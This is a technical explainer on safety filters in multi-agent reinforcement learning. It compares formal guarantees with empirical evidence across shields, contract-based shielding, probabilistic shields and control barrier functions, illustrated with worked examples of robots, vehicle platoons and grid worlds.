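# Formal guarantees and empirical evidence for safety filters in multi-agent reinforcement learning

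## Safety filters and the two kinds of evidence for them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as mobile robots, drones or driverless cars, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the learned rule that maps its observations to a proposed action. Its outcome also depends on what the other agents do. For example, two cars can each choose a sensible speed and still collide at a junction. Avoiding collisions therefore depends on the joint state and joint action, meaning the states and actions of all agents together.

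A safety filter sits between the policy and the environment, passing safe actions and changing unsafe ones. Two kinds of evidence can support the claim that a filter works. A formal guarantee is a proof that a safety property holds under stated assumptions. Empirical evidence comes from simulations or physical tests and includes any statistical bounds the results support. Many papers offer both, and readers can easily mistake one for the other.

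### The filter in the loop

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes the learning problem as a Markov game. At each step the agents observe a joint state s and each agent i chooses an action. The joint action a moves the environment to a new state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and agent i receives a reward that depends on s, a and s′. Each agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards.

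In this method, the filter is a shield, which engineers compute in advance from a finite model and a logical safety rule. The policies propose a joint action and the shield checks it. If the action is safe, the environment executes it unchanged. If not, the shield substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and every agent whose action it replaced receives a fixed punishment. In a small grid example, one agent stays put while its neighbour proposes to step into the same cell. The shield replaces the step with a wait and penalises the neighbour one point.

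The term "safety filter" has a narrow and a broad usage. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for a component that keeps the system safe at all times from a stated set of starting states. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also includes heuristic corrections that lack this guarantee. The broad usage is more convenient, as long as readers don't assume that everything called a safety filter has been proven safe.

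Many systems use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the training algorithm uses the joint state and other global information, but each finished policy acts only on what its own agent can observe. A filter that needs the joint state is therefore easy to use during training but awkward to use during execution. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) found that, with twenty agents, its centralised filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the control period, while the policy alone took 0.6 milliseconds per agent.

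Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy behind a safety filter using soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and then removed the filter. The resulting policy collided in 98% of episodes. During training, the filter had mapped many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so the algorithm overvalued those proposals because they led to good outcomes. Safety results measured with a filter in place therefore apply only to the policy and filter together.

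### Why a collision penalty does not exclude collisions

One problem with relying only on a reward penalty for each collision is that some collisions will still happen during training. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues point out that agents have to try unsafe actions to learn that those actions are unsafe.

The other difficulty remains however long training lasts. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) illustrate it with arithmetic in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Suppose an ordinary drive earns a reward between −1 and 1, and an accident has probability p and earns −r. The possibility of an accident then lowers the expected reward by about pr. If p is one in a million and r is 1,000, the expected loss is 0.001, which is less than the gain from a bolder style of overtaking that earns an extra 0.01 per drive. For the penalty to dominate ordinary rewards, r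 must be far larger than 1/p.

But the variance of the reward grows with pr², so it also becomes far larger than 1/p. With r at ten million, the expected loss is 10 and the variance is about a hundred million, nearly all of it from one drive in a million. A learning algorithm that estimates the direction of improvement from sampled drives learns very little from such a signal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore split the driving policy into a learned part that chooses manoeuvres and an untrained trajectory planner with hard constraints.

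A better penalty can still reduce collisions substantially, though it may not eliminate them. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) compares penalties in simulated traffic without any filter. Policies trained with a conventional time-to-collision penalty collided 0.86 times per kilometre on the map used for training. A penalty based on whether all vehicles could still brake to a standstill reduced this to 0.05, or one collision every twenty kilometres.

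### Safe now, and safe from now on

Garg and colleagues define a system as safe if, whenever it starts in the safe set, it never leaves. The safe set contains the joint states in which no agent is currently breaking a safety rule, so it can include states from which a later violation is unavoidable.

Two robots approach each other head-on in a corridor too narrow for passing. Each drives at 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and cannot reverse. A robot at speed v with braking rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so each needs 1 m and the pair needs 2 m. Suppose they are 1.5 m apart. The joint state lies in the safe set because they are not touching, but a collision is already unavoidable. Even if both brake as hard as they can, half a second later each has covered 0.75 m and they collide, each still moving at 1 m/s. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a paper on applying ideas from safety-critical control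 to generative AI, treats this as the field's basic problem and describes actions that violate nothing now but lead to states from which failure is unavoidable.

What a filter has to protect is therefore an invariant set: a part of the safe set in which some choice of allowed actions can keep the system forever. For the two robots, with speeds v₁ and v₂ towards each other and a gap g, it consists of the states in which

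g ≥ (v₁² + v₂²)/4.

At 2 m/s each, this requires 2 m. At 1 m/s each, half a metre is enough.

A real filter also makes decisions at intervals. With a control period of 0.1 s, the robots close another 0.4 m between decisions. If the gap is at least 2.4 m, the filter can let them hold their speed, because at least 2 m will remain at the next decision, enough for full braking. Below 2.4 m, it must intervene. The threshold also depends on the proposed actions. If both policies propose to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one period, the robots need a gap of 2.84 m, so at 2.6 m the filter can let them hold their speed but must block the acceleration.

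Braking to a standstill is the backup manoeuvre here, a fixed fallback that the filter can always switch to. The filter passes an action only if the backup manoeuvre will still work afterwards. This gives it recursive feasibility, which means that if it finds a safe action now, it will find one at every later step. Many filters express the set they protect through a barrier function, a function h of the state that is non-negative on that set, and limit how fast h can decrease. For the robots, h = g − (v₁² + v₂²)/4 is suitable. The plain gap, h = g, is not, since it is still positive at 1.5 m. Kim and colleagues note more generally that a geometric constraint need not guarantee that any action exists to prevent a later violation.

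A filter's certified set is the set of states its proof covers. In the narrow corridor, this set is the same as the invariant set above. If the corridor is wide enough for the robots to swerve past each other, the two sets differ. Robots 1.5 m apart may then be able to avoid a collision by swerving, but a filter that relies on braking has no proof for robots less than 2 m apart. It may also brake robots that were about to pass each other safely. Kim and colleagues identify this as a common source of excess caution in filters built on a backup manoeuvre.

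### What a guarantee assumes

Every formal guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property holds". *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) stresses that a guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. Xu and colleagues list most of their assumptions explicitly, so their filter for connected vehicles is a good example. The usual assumptions follow.

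- **Correct dynamics.** The agents move and brake as the model predicts, or deviate from it within a stated bound. Xu and colleagues limit their guarantee to their own equations of motion at the sampling instants, 0.1 s apart. A car at their speed limit of 50 km/h covers about 1.4 m between two of those instants.
- **Correct and timely measurements.** Their vehicles share states and routes over a reliable link without delay. Any difference between the dynamics, delays or measurements that a filter assumes and the real ones is a model error.
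- **A safe start.** The system has to begin in the certified set, and being in the safe set is not enough. A vehicle that joins later must not push the others out of it.
- **All relevant objects represented.** A theorem about pairs of vehicles and lane boundaries covers pairs of vehicles and lane boundaries. For their comparison with recorded human traffic, Xu and colleagues used only the stretches that contained cars and vans, with no pedestrians or cyclists.
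- **All agents obeying the filter.** If one robot in the corridor keeps driving, braking by the other only moves the place of the crash.
- **A solvable filter problem at every step.** Some authors prove this and others assume it. Xu and colleagues prove it for their filter and note that two earlier methods for connected vehicles took it for granted. In their tests, five filters that looked only one step ahead collided between 0.25 and 1.22 times per kilometre, and every collision followed a step at which the filter's constraints had no solution.

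None of these assumptions requires a well-trained policy, which is much of the appeal of filters. The theorem of Xu and colleagues holds for any policy, even on maps the policy has never seen, and the policy's quality affects only how smoothly traffic flows. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training or calibration and those in use, can ruin a policy's performance without affecting a guarantee of this type. It does affect the guarantee when the new situation also breaks an assumption or when the filter itself was learned from data.

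Whether a theorem is correct and whether its assumptions hold are separate questions, and Garg and colleagues compare methods on each, in columns labelled "theory" and "practice". They list filters as having guarantees in both, and learned certificates and constrained multi-agent learning as having them in theory only. Crediting filters as a class with guarantees in practice seems generous, because the class includes the five filters above that allowed collisions.

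### How strong a claim is

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with at least a given probability, and constraints that the design only encourages, for instance through a penalty. The third level gives no guarantee about any particular run. The following ranking of claims found in papers, strongest first, adds separate levels for test results below the proofs.

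1. **Safe on every run of the model.** Xu and colleagues prove that from any state in the certified set no vehicle hits another vehicle or a lane boundary at any sampling instant, if every vehicle applies the filter.
2. **Safe with at least a stated probability.** Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the filter and then removed the filter. For agents whose velocity the controller sets directly, they bound the probability of a collision. Their proof needs an assumption about coverage: no region of states may turn up in deployment more than C times as often as among the states used for imitation. The bound applies to each constraint at each step, so the figure for a whole journey can be a good deal larger.
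3. **A statistical bound from samples.** With a stated confidence, the failure rate lies below some number, provided that the test runs are independent draws from the situations that the system will meet in use.
4. **No violation observed.** The system ran a number of times and nothing collided.

The policies of Gadipudi and colleagues that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. If the episodes were independent and representative, this result would support an upper bound of roughly one collision in 600 episodes at 95% confidence, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that collisions never happen. The result also covers only one configuration. When three agents had to get past four obstacles, the same method with a full view of the scene collided in 7.3% or 8.3% of episodes, depending on the dynamics.

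The order reflects logical strength, which is not the same as usefulness. A proof that covers every run of an inaccurate model may be less useful than a modest bound measured on the actual machines.

A safety filter can have zero violations in a test without being guaranteed safe. Xu and colleagues ran ten unsafe policies behind eleven different filters, with 60 one-minute runs for each filter, and recorded collisions and whether the joint state ever left the certified set. Six filters had no collisions, but with two of these six the vehicles left the certified set, in 14 of 60 runs for one filter and in 4 of 60 for the other. At the worst of those moments, braking to a standstill would have missed the required clearance by 1.21 m. Counting only collisions would not have distinguished these two filters from the four that kept the vehicles in the certified set throughout.

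Robots can crash even when the theorem is correct if one of its assumptions is false, for example because a brake is weaker than modeled or a message arrives late. The simulations by Xu and colleagues could not have revealed such an error in the motion model because the simulator used the same equations of motion as the proof.

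## Shields computed from a finite model of the team

Shields have the simplest proofs of any safety filter. Because their models are finite, a program can check every case before the agents start learning. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, and a shield for the whole team requires every agent's intended action as input. Most of the methods below are designed to avoid one or both of these problems.

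### From a safety rule to a game

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier shield for single agents. Their method starts with a safety rule written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until" and "always" to ordinary logic. For example, the rule that agents never collide is □¬collision, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not".

Their worked example is a row of six cells, with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. At each step an agent moves left, moves right or stays. The shield observes only the distance d, which is the blue agent's position minus the orange agent's, so here d = −1. With the blue agent's action written first, the rule forbids the following:

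- d = 0, because both agents are then in the same cell;
- at d = −1, the joint actions (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay);
- at d = 1, the mirror images of those three.

The pair (right, left) is on the list because the agents would swap cells by driving through each other.

A program translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the history of observations and joint actions step by step. If the history breaks the rule, the automaton moves to a rejecting state. A second automaton, the abstraction, coarsely describes how the environment responds. In the example, it records how distances and joint actions relate.

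The two automata form a two-player safety game in which each state is a pair of states, one from each automaton. In every round, the environment produces an observation, the shield chooses a joint action, and both automata update their states. The shield wins if the rule automaton never rejects.

The winning region is the set of game states from which the shield can keep the rule unbroken whatever the environment does. To find it, the program starts with all the states where the rule is unbroken. It deletes any state where the environment can make a move that leaves the team no joint action leading back into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form an invariant set for the finite model. In a finite model of the narrow corridor, for example, a state where the two robots are still apart but can no longer stop in time may remain after the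 first round of deletions, but a later round removes it.

The shield then does little more than look up whether a joint action leads to a state in the winning region, and if so, the action counts as safe. In the example, the shield replaces (stay, left) with (stay, stay), and the orange agent receives the punishment. Changing as few actions as possible doesn't determine which agent has to give way, because (left, left) would be just as safe and would also change only one action, but the blue agent would then receive the punishment.

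Solving the game also identifies dangerous actions that the rule doesn't list. At d = −2 the rule lists no forbidden actions, but (right, left) would put both agents in the cell between them. That would make d = 0, which is outside the winning region, so the shield blocks the action.

### What the proof takes for granted

The shield is correct because every joint action that reaches the environment leads to a state in the winning region, and every state in that region has at least one such action. The rule automaton therefore never rejects, however long the run.

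The proof doesn't depend on the policies, but it does depend on the abstraction and on the observation function, which maps each joint state to what the shield observes. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues take both as given. They stress that the abstraction can be coarse, and suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough for a team of search-and-rescue robots. The proof still holds if the abstraction allows successor states that never occur, though the shield is then too cautious, but it no longer covers the real system if the abstraction leaves out a successor state that does occur.

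An abstraction in which (right, right) always preserves the distance is wrong at the end of the row. Suppose the blue agent is in cell 5 and the orange agent is in cell 6, the last cell. An agent that drives against the end wall stays where it is. The distance is −1 and both policies propose to move right. The rule allows this, and anywhere else in the row the agents would move along together. Here the orange agent can't move, and the blue agent drives into it. The engineer could add d = 0 as a possible successor, but then the shield would block (right, right) everywhere. It is better to let the shield observe positions as well as distance, though this makes the game larger. An obstacle missing from the abstraction causes the same kind of failure.

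### The first experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on six benchmark problems. Four were grid maps, each with two agents that learned with CQ-learning, an algorithm that lets agents act independently until it detects a conflict between them. They trained the agents for 1,000 episodes, evaluated them over ten more, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table also includes factored shields, which use a separate shield for each 3 × 3 block of the map.

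| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with one central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

Both kinds of shield eliminated collisions on every map. The central shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps, perhaps because the agents no longer had to learn from collisions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the policies learned with factored shields as similar in quality. That description fits ISR, but on the MIT map the reward with factored shields was only about half that with the central shield.

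Raising the collision penalty instead of using a shield did not reliably eliminate collisions under independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the others. To avoid the penalty, some agents on the MIT and SUNY maps stopped trying to reach their targets.

In the other two problems, four agents moved in open space and were trained with MADDPG, a deep-learning algorithm with centralised training and decentralised execution. In 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one problem and about 14,419 in the other. Agents with factored shields never collided. In the problem with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones.

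The zeros follow from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the software works. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues restricted positions in the originally continuous open-space environment to multiples of 0.1 so that a finite model would fit. The experiments therefore don't test how well a finite model describes real robots. The reward figures are more informative, because no theorem predicts how much a shield reduces performance.

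### Why the cost explodes, and factored shields

Computing a central shield requires checking every joint action in every joint state. On a 5 × 5 grid with five actions per agent, one agent has 25 × 5 = 125 combinations of cell and action. Two agents have 125², or 15,625, and four have 125⁴, about 244 million. A good abstraction reduces these numbers, but they usually still grow exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute central shields for more than two agents on their grid maps.

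In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) reached the same limit with a platoon of three cars, of which the agents controlled only two. They stopped the computation after twelve hours, when it was less than 3% complete.

Factored shields limit the computation by dividing the map into regions, each with its own shield. In the row of six cells, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. Each shield's game includes only its own cells and a fixed maximum number of agents, so a larger map needs more shields but no larger games. The shields aren't tied to particular agents. An agent at a border requests to leave one shield and join the next.

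Suppose that the orange agent wants to move from cell 4 to cell 3 while the blue agent stays in cell 3. The left-hand shield rejects the orange agent's request to join, and a coordination step then makes the orange agent stay in cell 4, even if the right-hand shield has allowed it to leave. The right-hand shield must therefore keep other agents out of cell 4 until the orange agent has left. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build the worst case, a rejected request, into each shield's game, and their proof for factored shields depends on it.

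The proof also depends on a default action that is always safe, which in the grid is staying put. A car moving at 50 km/h has no such action. The modelled state would have to include the car's speed, and the border between two shields would have to allow for its braking distance.

Brorholt and colleagues add that factored shields greatly reduce computation only when few agents meet, because the computation for a crowded block again grows exponentially. Dynamic shielding lets shields split and merge as the situation changes. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* claims formal safety guarantees for it. Brorholt and colleagues dispute that such guarantees hold for a 2023 version by Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, whose shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Such a shield can steer the agents into a state that is safe for the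 next few steps but makes a later safety violation unavoidable.

### Splitting a shield between agents

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) distinguishes post-shielding, which replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it, from pre-shielding, which removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The shields above replace actions, and they need the joint action to do so. If agents can't communicate during execution, each one needs a mask, a list of the actions it may take, that it can compute alone. Every combination of actions the masks allow must be safe.

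That requirement can rule out the team's best safe action, as *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates with a 2 × 2 example. Each of two agents chooses 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. The team's reward favours (1,0). A central shield would permit (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), so the team could choose (1,0). If each agent instead has its own mask, which must be safe whatever its teammate does, agent 1 may not choose 1 because agent 2 might also choose 1, and the same applies to agent 2. Both masks then allow only 0, which leaves (0,0) as the only joint action.

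In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) use a less restrictive method that splits a finished central shield into local ones. According to Adalat and colleagues, the procedure starts from a joint action known to be safe and adds actions to the agents' masks as long as every combination stays safe. Each agent must also remain able to tell which state the shield is in.

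In the 2 × 2 example, this procedure does better than permitting only (0,0). Starting from (0,0), it can add 1 to agent 1's mask, which also permits (1,0), the team's best action. It must then stop, because adding 1 to agent 2's mask would permit (1,1). If it had extended agent 2's mask first, the team would have kept (0,1) and lost (1,0). The procedure as described does not consider reward, so whether the team keeps its best action depends on which mask the procedure extends first.

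Melcer and colleagues report that agents with these local shields performed about as well as agents with a central shield in several tasks. A poster by Melcer (2024) reports that shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including one where agents have momentum, while unshielded agents had thousands during training.

The first version required all agents to observe the same information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, address the case where agents observe different information. Their later *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does not use a given model or safety rule, so safety depends on what the shield has learned.

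Splitting a central shield solves the communication problem, but the central shield must still be computed first. The method therefore cannot be used for teams too large for that computation.

### Guarantees passed along a chain

Brorholt and colleagues compute each agent's shield from the variables that agent observes, so they don't need a central shield. In their platoon, the front car drives randomly, and each car behind it observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Every second, each following car brakes at 2 m/s², coasts or accelerates at 2 m/s². All gaps must stay between 0 and 200 m.

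If each car is required only to keep a safe gap to the car in front, no shield exists for any car except the rearmost. Any other car might be hit from behind, and a crash brings both cars to an uncontrollable stop, so the car that was hit can no longer keep its own gap within bounds.

The solution is to compute each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind won't hit it. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield guarantees its gap to the car ahead without any such assumption. That guarantee justifies the assumption for the next car, and so on towards the front. In this method, called ordered assume-guarantee reasoning, the program computes each agent's shield in a model that excludes behaviour ruled out by earlier agents' guarantees. A theorem shows that the shields together keep the team safe. The order prevents circular arguments in which two cars' guarantees depend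 on each other.

Local shields took far less time to compute than a central one. Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum gap between cars to 50 m so that computing a central shield for three cars was feasible. This took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the local shields. For gaps up to 200 m, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it served all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten because the cars all face the same problem. In a second test, the shields took less than a second to compute for ten connected chemical production units that must not overflow or run empty.

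Brorholt and colleagues also measured how shielding affected performance, using scores where lower is better. In the platoon, the score is the sum of the gaps between cars over a 100-second episode. The shielded agents scored 26,435, against about 71,900 for a random baseline. The best unshielded policy, trained with the standard algorithm MAPPO and a penalty for unsafe states, scored 16,854, but on inspection they found the cars driving very close together, at the risk of a crash. In the chemical plant, the shielded agents scored 172, better than MAPPO's 291.

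The weak point is the choice of guarantees, which Brorholt and colleagues supply by hand and describe as an art to find. In a platoon, the right guarantee is obvious to anyone who drives, but at a junction it may be hard to find an order for the cars because their safety depends on one another in a loop.

### Contracts that agents certify together

Adalat and colleagues allow the loop. Their contracts give every agent a local obligation, written in temporal logic, and each agent may rely on all the others keeping theirs. In the 2 × 2 example, agent 2 commits to always choosing 0. Agent 1's mask can then include both 0 and 1, so the team regains (1,0), while (1,1) stays impossible. The team loses (0,1), which doesn't matter here because the reward favours (1,0).

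Mutual reliance is risky if each agent keeps its promise only on condition that the others keep theirs, since all the promises might then fail at once. The method avoids this by certifying the contract as a whole, with two checks:

1. The obligations together must logically imply the team's safety rule.
2. The starting state must lie in a modified winning region. A state survives the deletions only if every agent can have a non-empty mask such that all combinations of permitted actions lead back into the region.

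The proof is by induction. The team starts in the region, and any combination of permitted actions keeps it there, so no obligation ever fails. The agents don't need to communicate during an episode if each can compute its own mask from its observations and its knowledge of which contract is in force.

A computer search produces a library of certified contracts before training begins. During training, a selection algorithm tries them and increasingly favours those with high team reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so one proof covers each whole episode. If the library contains a contract that permits the best safe policy, that policy remains available to the team, but Adalat and colleagues don't prove that the agents will find it.

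The experiments covered 15 variants of learning algorithms in six environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. In three of the environments, no shield made of independent masks existed for the chosen safety rule. One of these is Pressure Plate, where two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The rule requires that the runner can always get back until someone reaches the goal. Unless the door holders commit to staying on their plates, a safe mask must keep the runner out of the doorways. The contract obliges them to stay, so the runner can go through.

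In environments where independent masks existed, teams using contracts earned more reward than teams using the masks, and almost as much as a centrally controlled team with a shield. The search certified between 1 and 390 contracts per environment. For the car platoon, it certified 22 of 12,001 candidates.

These are small problems, with two or three learning agents each. The platoon had three cars, with speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps up to 20, whereas Brorholt and colleagues used ten cars, with speeds from −10 to 20 m/s and gaps up to 200 m. The platoon was smaller because the model used for certification still contains the state of the whole team, so it grows exponentially, and the program must solve a game for each candidate that passes the first check. Adalat and colleagues report that contracts added no material training time, but that excludes the time spent building the library. Contracts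 remove communication during execution and recover useful cooperation, but they don't yet make large teams tractable.

The guarantee also requires the finite abstraction to be exact for the shielding problem. It must preserve every possible successor state that matters to the obligations and the truth of every statement in them. A grid world can meet this condition because it is already finite, but the condition is hard to meet for physical robots with continuous positions and speeds. If the abstraction included some extra successors, the shield would still be safe but more cautious, and the result about keeping the best policy would no longer hold.

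### Shields that limit probability

All the shields so far are computed from which successor states are possible, regardless of how likely they are. Wrong probabilities therefore can't invalidate the safety proof, as long as the list of possible successors is complete. But a shield can become useless when it has to guard against very rare events. If a robot slips into the neighbouring cell once in ten thousand steps, the shield must allow for a slip at every step, and in a tight space the winning region may be empty.

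A probabilistic shield accepts some risk. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, protect one learning agent among others whose behaviour follows assumed probabilities. While the agent carries out one task, such as driving down a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each task it could choose next. The risk of a task is the smallest probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent chooses as safely as possible afterwards. If val(t) is the risk of task t and m is the lowest risk among the available tasks, the shield permits t when

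δ · val(t) ≤ m,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strictness. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits tasks up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest task has a risk of 1%, the limit is 2%. If the safest has a risk of 20%, the limit is 40%. This relative threshold always leaves the agent something to do, whereas a fixed limit might block every task. But it doesn't keep the absolute risk low.

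A shield computed online also examines only situations the agent is about to face. In a two-player version of Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Könighofer and colleagues report that an earlier probabilistic shield, computed in advance for a similar map and a horizon of ten steps, took about six hours. With a horizon of 15 steps, their shielded player never lost through a collision and won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% without the shield.

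However, the finite horizon weakens the guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues use one because the probability of an eventual violation is often 1, which would make all tasks look equally bad. A shield that looks 15 steps ahead has no proof of recursive feasibility, since a collision may be unavoidable at step 16. In multi-agent learning, the assumed probabilities may also understate the risk, because other agents that are learning change their behaviour during training.

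*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) studies a softer shield, which forbids an action only if the shield's model gives it no chance of being safe. The shield multiplies the probability of each action by the action's estimated chance of being safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a policy chooses equally between an action with a 90% chance of being safe and one with a 30% chance. With the shield, the agent takes the riskier action 25% of the time instead of 50%, and the overall chance of a safe step rises from 60% to 75%. The paper proves that each agent's shielded policy is at least as safe as its original one, measured by the shield's own model. It states that this is an improvement in expectation, with no guarantee for any single step.

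## Barrier-function filters for continuous motion

Shields need a finite model, so engineers have to round a robot's position and speed to a limited set of values. Barrier-function filters avoid this rounding by working directly with the equations of motion. The proof of safety takes only a few lines of calculus, but it is hard to find a function to which the proof applies.

### The barrier condition

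Let h be a barrier function that is negative everywhere outside the set to be kept. As the agents move, h changes, and the filter requires that at every moment

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant chosen by the engineer. When h is large, the condition lets it fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks along with h, and at h = 0 no further decrease is allowed.

To see why this is enough, multiply the condition by exp(αt), which is always positive. By the product rule, the result is the derivative of h(t)·exp(αt):

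d/dt [h(t)·exp(αt)] = exp(αt)·(dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0.

So h(t)·exp(αt) never decreases. It starts at h(0), which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−αt).

If h(0) is non-negative, the right-hand side is too, so h never becomes negative and the set is invariant.

The bound also holds if a disturbance has pushed the agents outside the set, provided they have actions that satisfy the condition there. In that case h(0) is negative and the right-hand side rises towards zero, so the agents move back towards the set.

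Any sufficiently smooth increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) uses γh³, where γ is a positive constant, which permits h to decrease faster far from the boundary and more slowly close to it.

### Finding the closest allowed action

Many robot models have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the joint state and u the joint action. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u), where ∇h is the gradient of h. In any given state, this expression is linear in u, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality on the action. The filter solves the following problem at each decision:

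minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αh ≥ 0 and the limits on u.

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. If the proposed action already satisfies the constraints, it is the solution, and the filter leaves it unchanged.

With two robots, the program is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that they face each other on a line, control their velocities directly and can reverse. Let w₁ and w₂ be their speeds towards each other and let h be the gap d between them. The gap shrinks at the rate w₁ + w₂, so the barrier condition becomes

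w₁ + w₂ ≤ αd.

With α = 2 per second and a gap of d = 1.5 m, the robots may approach each other at a combined speed of up to 3 m/s. If the policies output speeds of w₁ = 2 m/s and w₂ = 1.4 m/s, the total is 0.4 m/s too high. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared changes, slows each robot by 0.2 m/s, to 1.8 and 1.2 m/s. In general, the filter slows each robot by half the excess, (w₁ + w₂ − αd)/2. Gadipudi and colleagues derive the same formula for motion in a plane, where the filter changes only the velocity along the line between the robots.

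The filter splits the correction evenly, regardless of which robot caused the problem, because the program minimises the total change. For example, at a gap of 0.5 m, the limit on closing speed is 1 m/s. If robot 1 proposes 2 m/s towards robot 2 and robot 2 proposes to stand still, the filter slows robot 1 to 1.5 m/s and makes robot 2 back away at 0.5 m/s.

Suppose both policies always propose 2 m/s. The filter does nothing until the gap has shrunk to 2 m. After t more seconds the gap is 2·exp(−2t) metres, which is 27 cm after one second and never reaches zero. With α = 4, the filter would not intervene until the gap was 1 m, and would then slow the robots more sharply. For these robots, the proof holds for any positive α.

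The program always has a solution here because standing still keeps h constant, which satisfies the condition wherever h ≥ 0. Gadipudi and colleagues apply the same argument to a whole team with velocity control and fixed obstacles, since standing still satisfies all the constraints at once.

### When the action is an acceleration

Real robots can't change their speed instantly, so treating the action as an acceleration is more realistic. The gap alone then no longer works as a barrier function, because its rate of change is −(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the robots' current speeds towards each other, and this doesn't depend on the acceleration. If the robots are already closing too fast, the barrier condition is false whatever action the filter chooses.

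A high-order barrier function solves this by applying the condition twice. Gadipudi and colleagues use a version that they credit to Xiao and Belta (2019). It defines a second function,

ψ = dh/dt + α₁h,

and requires dψ/dt + α₂ψ ≥ 0. The derivative of ψ contains the second derivative of h, so the accelerations now appear. If ψ starts non-negative, the proof above shows that it stays non-negative. But ψ ≥ 0 is itself the barrier condition for h, so the same proof then shows that h stays non-negative. The robots must start with both h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0, which rules out states where they are apart but approaching too fast.

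For the two robots, ψ ≥ 0 means v₁ + v₂ ≤ α₁d, and the condition on ψ limits their combined acceleration towards each other to

α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)(v₁ + v₂).

Gadipudi and colleagues use α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 4. Suppose the robots in the narrow corridor, which can brake at 2 m/s² and can't reverse, are 2 m apart and each moving toward the other at 2 m/s. Then ψ = 0, so the state is just inside the protected set. The formula gives 16 − 24 = −8 m/s², so each robot would have to brake at 4 m/s², twice its limit. Gadipudi and colleagues simulated drones that could accelerate at 6 m/s², which could meet the condition in a head-on approach like this one.

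Changing α₂ doesn't help in this state, because when ψ = 0 the required braking is α₁ times the closing speed. Lowering α₁ to 1 keeps the required braking within the robots' limits as long as neither exceeds 2 m/s, but the filter must then keep them at least 4 m apart when each drives at that speed.

### Candidate and valid barrier functions

The high-order barrier with α₁ = 2 satisfies the algebra of the proof but asks the corridor robots for braking they don't have. Xu and colleagues call a function a candidate barrier function if its non-negative values merely define the set to be kept. It is valid only if the agents can always satisfy the barrier condition. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, a paper on checking barriers represented by neural networks, state two requirements:

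- every state with h ≥ 0 lies in the safe set;
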